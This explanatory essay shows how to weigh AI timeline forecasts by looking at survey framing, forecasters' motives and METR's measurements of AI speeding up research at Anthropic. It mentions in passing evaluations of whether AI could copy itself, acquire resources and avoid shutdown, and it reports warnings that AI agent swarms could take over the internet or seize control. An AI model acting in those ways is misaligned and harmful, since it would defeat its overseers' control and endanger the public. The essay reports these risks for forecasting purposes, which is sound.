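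The participants exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They focused on events that could happen by 2030, such as an independent evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about the risk afterwards. One of the best cruxes was expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

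Neither group moved much toward the other. According to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), they disagreed mainly about AI's long-term future and about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before believing in something as unusual as human extinction, while the worried group thought building machines smarter than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

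Part of the dispute was about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours highlighted this result in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), after interviewing Ezra Karger, who worked on the project. A sceptic who gives a tiny risk by 2100 may therefore mostly mean that dangerous AI is a long way off.

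In Vox, Dylan Matthews argued that a lack of information can't explain the disagreement, because the participants had seen so much of the other side's evidence and hardly changed their minds. That seems right, but motivated reasoning and honest differences in starting assumptions both remain possible explanations. Debaters who were assigned a side by coin toss also barely changed their estimates after listening to opposing arguments for an hour. The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it also can't show how most forecasters would respond.

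Searching for cruxes is useful even when nobody changes their mind, because it produces commitments that others can check. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 32% chance of arriving by 2036 and names a test that AI has a 20% chance of passing next year. The forecaster says they would move to 60% if AI passes and to 25% if it fails, which is consistent with their current forecast because 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 25 = 32. If AI fails the test and the forecaster stays at 32%, a reader can ask why they didn't move to 25%.

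### Years, probabilities and the order of questions

How a survey frames its question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition of AGI, according to Sarma and colleagues. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, and others for the chance that it will arrive within a given number of years. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers, but asking for probabilities at fixed dates tends to produce later timelines.

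An organiser with an agenda could therefore get an earlier date just by asking for years. A shift of 10 to 15 years is larger than the three-year effect the debating experiments would suggest for taking a side. A reader should check whether two surveys used the same question wording before attributing a gap between them to motive.

Asking a question both ways reveals contradictory forecasts, which respondents can then correct. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues contacted participants whose forecasts contradicted each other and let them revise their answers, though this made little difference to the group results. After these checks, 11% to 21% of the economists' sets of answers, depending on the question, were still inconsistent, perhaps partly because of the curves the researchers fitted to them.

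Very small probabilities are even more sensitive to format. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people asked for a percentage gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others, who answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Most forecasts of AGI dates don't involve such small probabilities, but a claim that AGI could arrive "as early as" next year might.

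The answer options also matter. LEAP's "slow" scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. The critic who noticed the voting problem also complained that no option described a near standstill, so the label "slow" might make considerable progress seem like the minimum. One of the researchers replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. An organiser can measure the effect of the missing option by offering it as a fourth choice to a random half of the panel.

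Asking respondents for a date before asking which policy they prefer should also help. Someone who has just chosen "pause" may look for a date that justifies it. Similarly, bargainers made more biased predictions when they knew their side before reading the evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI timelines, but randomly varying the order of the questions would be an easy way to do so. Most campaigners already know which policy they want when they open the questionnaire, so changing the order can remove only the bias that the questionnaire adds.

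Anonymity costs less than a large prize as a safeguard, but it works less well on a small panel, where a job title and an employer may be enough to identify someone. An anonymous campaigner can still try to shift the group's published result, although one person has little effect on the median of a large panel. If the organiser keeps a private code for each respondent, people can still build a track record for accuracy.

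### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire below uses LEAP's 2026 definition of AGI, which the organiser should print at the top. A random half of the respondents should see question 2 before question 1. Respondents should not be able to change a date after reaching the policy questions, except for the correction in question 3.

1. What is the probability that AGI will exist by the end of 2028, 2031, 2036, 2046 and 2076?
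2. In which year does the probability reach 10%, 50% and 90%? Write "never" if it doesn't.
3. Do your answers to questions 1 and 2 match? If not, change whichever looks wrong to you.
4. What do you think the other respondents' median probability for 2036 will be?
5. Which event that could happen by the end of 2027 would most change your probability for 2036? How likely is the event, and what would your probability be if it happened and if it didn't?
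6. Suppose governments began enforcing a worldwide pause on training larger AI models tomorrow, and everything else stayed the same. What would your probability for 2036 be?
7. Suppose you learned that AGI would arrive in 2029 unless governments adopted new policies. Would you favour a pause, licences for the largest models, public money for faster development, no new rules, or something else? What if the year were 2036, 2046 or 2076?
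8. Which of those policies do you favour today?
9. Would you or your employer gain if the public expected AGI sooner? Would either of you gain if the public expected it later?

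## Three current timeline claims assessed step by step

Few public forecasters have answered a questionnaire like this one, so readers usually must piece the answers together from essays, interviews and company documents. Three well-known claims make good practice because they come from forecasters who want different things. The AI Futures Project wants AI development to slow down. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wants both investment and safety rules. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and would rather make society resilient to its harms than drastically limit the technology.

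A reader can assess each claim in the same way. The first step is to write down exactly what the claim is, what strategy it supports, and which date would help that strategy. The reader then checks whether the speaker seems sincere, looks for evidence that doesn't require trusting the speaker, adjusts accordingly, and notes what is still uncertain. Some of the best evidence on all three claims comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

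### METR's measurements in November 2026

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3x or 3x. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup.

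The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup.

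Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

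Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

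The doubling time is more reliable than the 27-hour horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 27-hour horizon could really be 12 hours or 62. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

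METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These measurements are most relevant to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the automation of AI research. They cover Amodei's company, but not the dangers he warns about. For Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, they help to show whether automating tasks speeds up AI research, but not how quickly hospitals or law firms will change. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the speedup as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence.

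### The AI Futures Project

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assumed in both forecasts that nobody would deliberately slow development much.

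The group wants the whole industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially, and then wants governments to reach an international agreement. An early date makes this more urgent. The group's forecasts have moved both earlier and later since April 2025.

| When | Forecast | What moved it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028 | It had been 2027 when work on the scenario began |
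| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is the end of 2030, and for an Automated Coder late 2029 | Progress without big jumps, and a new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in time horizons, and an impressive new model |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue |
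| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The milestones differ, so the rows don't form a single series. The starting point of 2027 also needs care, because some team members had medians as late as the early 2030s. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

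People outside the group could see the evidence for the later dates forecast in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that models might complete eight-hour software tasks by August 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. In its new model, released that December, the group also assumed that partly automated research would speed up progress less than "AI 2027" had suggested.

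Part of the April 2026 revision rested on judgement. AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo had cut the doubling time he used for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. He had also cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would have to handle, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

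In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, kept the method based on time horizons but added two others, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster gave the three methods weights and combined them. The group trusted the programmers' speedup most, and explained that method with a simplified version that gives similar results. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as productive and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. He assumed that the gain, meaning the factor minus one, doubled every five months:

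- growth needed in the gain: (20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19 times
- doublings needed: log₂(19) ≈ 4.2
- time needed: 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028

Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would have led to a forecast of late 2027. Kokotajlo used the slower figure, partly because he deferred to researchers who thought the gain was growing more slowly. This is a small sign of sincerity, since the faster figure suited his strategy better and he had data to justify it.

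Lengthening the forecast in 2025 was a bigger one, because it exposed a group known for the year 2027 to ridicule. Kokotajlo also left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) His refusal suggests he means his warnings, but it doesn't show which date he expects.

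The speed of the group's updates points mildly the other way. It published its November update five days after METR's report, warning that the analysis might contain errors, whereas it moved its dates later gradually over most of 2025. But that could be because METR's report was a single event, while slow progress takes months to notice.

In a footnote to the August update, the group's forecasters also acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views when choosing their estimates. They had tried not to look at the results first, though Lifland had seen the simplified model's output before choosing his. Their frank admission concerns motivated reasoning, which sincerity checks can't detect.

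For the November forecast, readers can consult METR's figures directly. Lifland and colleagues convert them into a 1.7-fold speedup caused by AI. One way to get this number is to use AI's 80% share as an exponent, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. The same calculation with the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3.

METR's estimate of 1.7 surprised the group too. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given under a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Either the model was badly wrong about how soon AI would speed up research, or METR's estimate is too high. The group concluded that the model was wrong and tried several other methods, which mostly gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods are far from independent, because most use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. One extrapolates the speedups that employees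 report, and METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI's models have been getting better at predicting text much faster than before, but two broad capability indexes show no similar acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times Google's.

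The group's grade for its own scenario depends heavily on the choice of measure. It had estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in "AI 2027". A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, and that by the group's own estimate AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the group had predicted. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. By November the group thought that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a fast reversal could be a real acceleration, but it also suggests that nobody can measure this effect well.

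To adjust, suppose that before November a reader gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The reader judges METR's report to be three times as likely if one will arrive by then as if one won't, which raises the estimate to 35%. The group's forecast rests mainly on the same report, so the reader should count only what its modelling adds. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, the estimate rises to 41%.

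| Likelihood ratio for METR's report | METR's report alone | With the group's modelling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the speedup is about 2) | 35% | 41% |
| 1.5 (the speedup is about 1.4) | 21% | 26% |

All of these inputs are judgements. But in this example, ignoring the group lowers the probability by only five or six percentage points, while accepting the lower estimate of the speedup lowers it by about 15. Examining METR's measurement is therefore more useful to a reader than examining the group's motives.

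*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other forecasters moving to earlier dates after the report. They were reacting to the same evidence, so their revisions barely add to it. The surprise of METR's team is more informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it had no early forecast of its own to defend.

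### Dario Amodei

In his latest dated warning, on 12 September 2026, Amodei said that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). Six months is the earliest case, with no probability attached, and it refers to a danger rather than to AGI. His earlier statements also vary in what they predict.

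| When | Statement | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "Powerful AI", smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer | Models match or beat skilled people on most of METR's coding tasks, but not on its judgement tasks |
| March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | 80% of Anthropic's own merged code by May 2026 |
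| May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | He gave the same range for large job losses in June 2026 |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further | Open until January 2028 |
| September 2026 | Agent swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months | Too soon to judge, since March 2027 is the earliest date he gave |

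The coding forecast is the easiest to check. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes the 80% figure to Anthropic. That figure came 14 months after the forecast, more than twice the longest wait the forecaster had given, even though it describes his own company, where AI was probably writing an unusually large share of the code. He was still far closer than anyone who thought programmers would hardly use AI.

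Anthropic needs investors, and in November 2026 it sold shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Forecasting an early date helps it raise money. It also supports Amodei's argument that governments should require tests and audits of the most capable models before release. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that in September he went further and asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

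The same kind of date therefore serves both aims, but they require conflicting responses to it. Investors who took the call for a slowdown seriously would expect slower growth, so making that call two months before selling shares was a commercial risk. However, a slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect a leading company from its rivals.

Estimates of how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's research involve a different interest. The company has promised extra precautions if AI doubles its pace of progress, so an estimate just below a doubling is convenient for it, though an investor might prefer a higher one.

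In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the document, where it put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

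METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models available in mid-July were low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. By early November, the filing for the share sale stated that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review.

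The public and private versions did not contradict each other, and Anthropic chose to show METR the private one. But the public version left out the doubt most relevant to the threshold, which made AI progress look slower. Someone who suspected hype would have expected the opposite. Amodei had been similarly restrained in a June interview, summarised in Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), where he estimated that AI boosted research productivity by 20 to 30% and that this boost was rising exponentially.

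Anthropic's spending is a weaker check on this claim, because it can pay off without powerful AI. Amodei said in June that delaying the release of a model called Mythos for safety reasons had cost the company sales. That is consistent with a sincere belief in the danger, whatever date he expects powerful AI to arrive.

Amodei has long known that his forecasts can look like self-promotion. In his 2024 essay he wrote that AI companies praising their technology can come across as propagandists, and gave this as one reason he had said more about risks than benefits. Focusing on risks doesn't fully answer the charge of self-promotion, since warnings also advertise how powerful a product is. In September 2026 he told CBS News that the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

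Salvaggio connects METR's report to the share sale and describes METR as having close ties to the industry. The report appeared about two weeks before the shares began trading, but METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it published the unwelcome finding about the early warning threshold on the same day. The redactions are a better reason for caution because, although Anthropic could not change METR's conclusions, it decided which evidence the public would see.

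Company leaders' past forecasts can be used to adjust their current ones. Todd found that things they expected in six months took six to 18, so Amodei's September warning would apply to between March 2027 and March 2028. His coding forecast suggests the later half of that range. Adding a further delay to account for the share sale would count the same motive twice.

The correction still doesn't supply the missing probability. If what Amodei described hasn't happened by the end of March 2027, he can truthfully reply that he only said it "could". A warning from Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, is easier to use because it includes a rough probability. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), Christiano thought the chance that AI would seize control in the next 12 months was closer to 10% than to 1%. Amodei's statement is compatible with either number, so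 it is a reason to examine the danger but should hardly change a reader's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They don't give a date for AGI, and they argue in a later essay that AGI isn't a useful milestone. Their claim therefore lacks a dated milestone and a probability, which are among the five parts of a complete claim.

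Narayanan made a more testable claim in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated the company's research tasks. He predicted that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden jump. He argued that people can hand a task to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, but that the work connecting tasks is hard to specify and will stay with humans. In software, AI already wrote nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies released products only moderately faster.

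Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning that institutions prepare to absorb and recover from harm, over measures such as restricting who may build powerful models. Slow change leaves time for this, so a long timeline helps their case. They also have a personal stake. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call the essay the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned a book for 2027. Sudden, AI-driven change before then would be awkward for them.

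Narayanan and Kapoor's handling of evidence suggests that they believe what they write. When many people were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and took this as support for the essay, the two replied that these people might have misunderstood the essay. In 2026 Narayanan set aside their own research on the weaknesses of AI agents, because developers might soon overcome those weaknesses. Someone looking only for support would have used both the disappointment and the research. However, the GPT-5 reply also shows that the thesis depends little on what models can do, which makes it harder to disprove.

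Narayanan has also adapted the strategy. He now describes a fully automated loop, in which AI improves AI without human oversight, as a better target for regulation than computing power. Regulating that loop would limit AI development, though more narrowly than a pause would.

Neither author seems to have answered a direct accusation of motivated forecasting. They come closest in their 2025 guide, where one section discusses how hard it is to understand one worldview when you are committed to another. They were comparing their essay with "AI 2027", and the point applies to both.

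The AI Futures Project extended the trend in the same Anthropic chart that Narayanan used and projected a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. Both agree that AI is automating tasks quickly, but they disagree about whether this makes the whole research process much faster. METR's report addresses this question. If AI caused most of a twofold speedup at Anthropic, then automating tasks has already sped up progress there, well before the last human bottlenecks disappear.

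Suppose a reader had given a 70% chance to the view that automating research tasks would speed up progress only slightly. If METR's result is three times as likely when that view is false, the reader should lower that chance to 44%. The drop would be smaller for someone who trusts the all-developer figure. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, where Narayanan expects AI to do well.

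The results of METR's judgement tasks support the essay more. Designing a useful evaluation is the kind of loosely defined work that Narayanan expects people to keep doing, and the models failed at it. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised and that researchers had much more to do before they fully understood AI's abilities. Their failure also counts against a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving within months, since such a system would have to do this work better than people. But models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the finding may soon be out of date.

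METR's results give almost no reason to correct the wider claim that AI will take decades to change the economy. Electricity and the internet are a reasonable reference class for it, though neither could help improve itself. The forecasters' interest in the claim justifies only a small discount, because most of their argument uses public history that anyone can check. The lack of dates is a bigger problem. A reader could ask them for the probability that AI will fully automate research at one leading company by the end of 2028, and for a measure of economic change that would prove them wrong.

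### The three assessments compared

The word "judgement" marks each adjustment that another careful reader could reasonably make differently.

| Step | AI Futures Project | Dario Amodei | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Agent swarms could take over the internet as early as March 2027 | AI's effects will take decades, and automating tasks won't cause a sudden jump |
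| Strategy | Pause or slow frontier AI | Raise capital, require safety tests, slow the industry | Resilience, with limits on fully automated self-improvement |
| Helpful direction | Earlier | Earlier dates, but a current speedup below two | Later |
| Sincerity | Good: moved to later dates in 2025 | Fairly good, but the public report left out private doubts | Good: turned down convenient evidence |
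| Evidence that doesn't rely on the speaker | METR's speedup estimate, much of it redacted | Past forecasts by AI company leaders, and his own on coding | The history of other technologies, and METR's judgement tasks |
| Adjustment | Judgement: from 15% to about 41% by the end of 2027, or 26% if the speedup is 1.4 | Record: multiply the wait by one to three. Judgement: favour the later half | Judgement: from 70% to 44% that automating tasks speeds up research only slightly. Judgement: a small discount on slow diffusion |
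| Remaining uncertainty | Whether the speedup is real, and whether it will continue | What probability he had in mind | What result, by what date, would prove them wrong |
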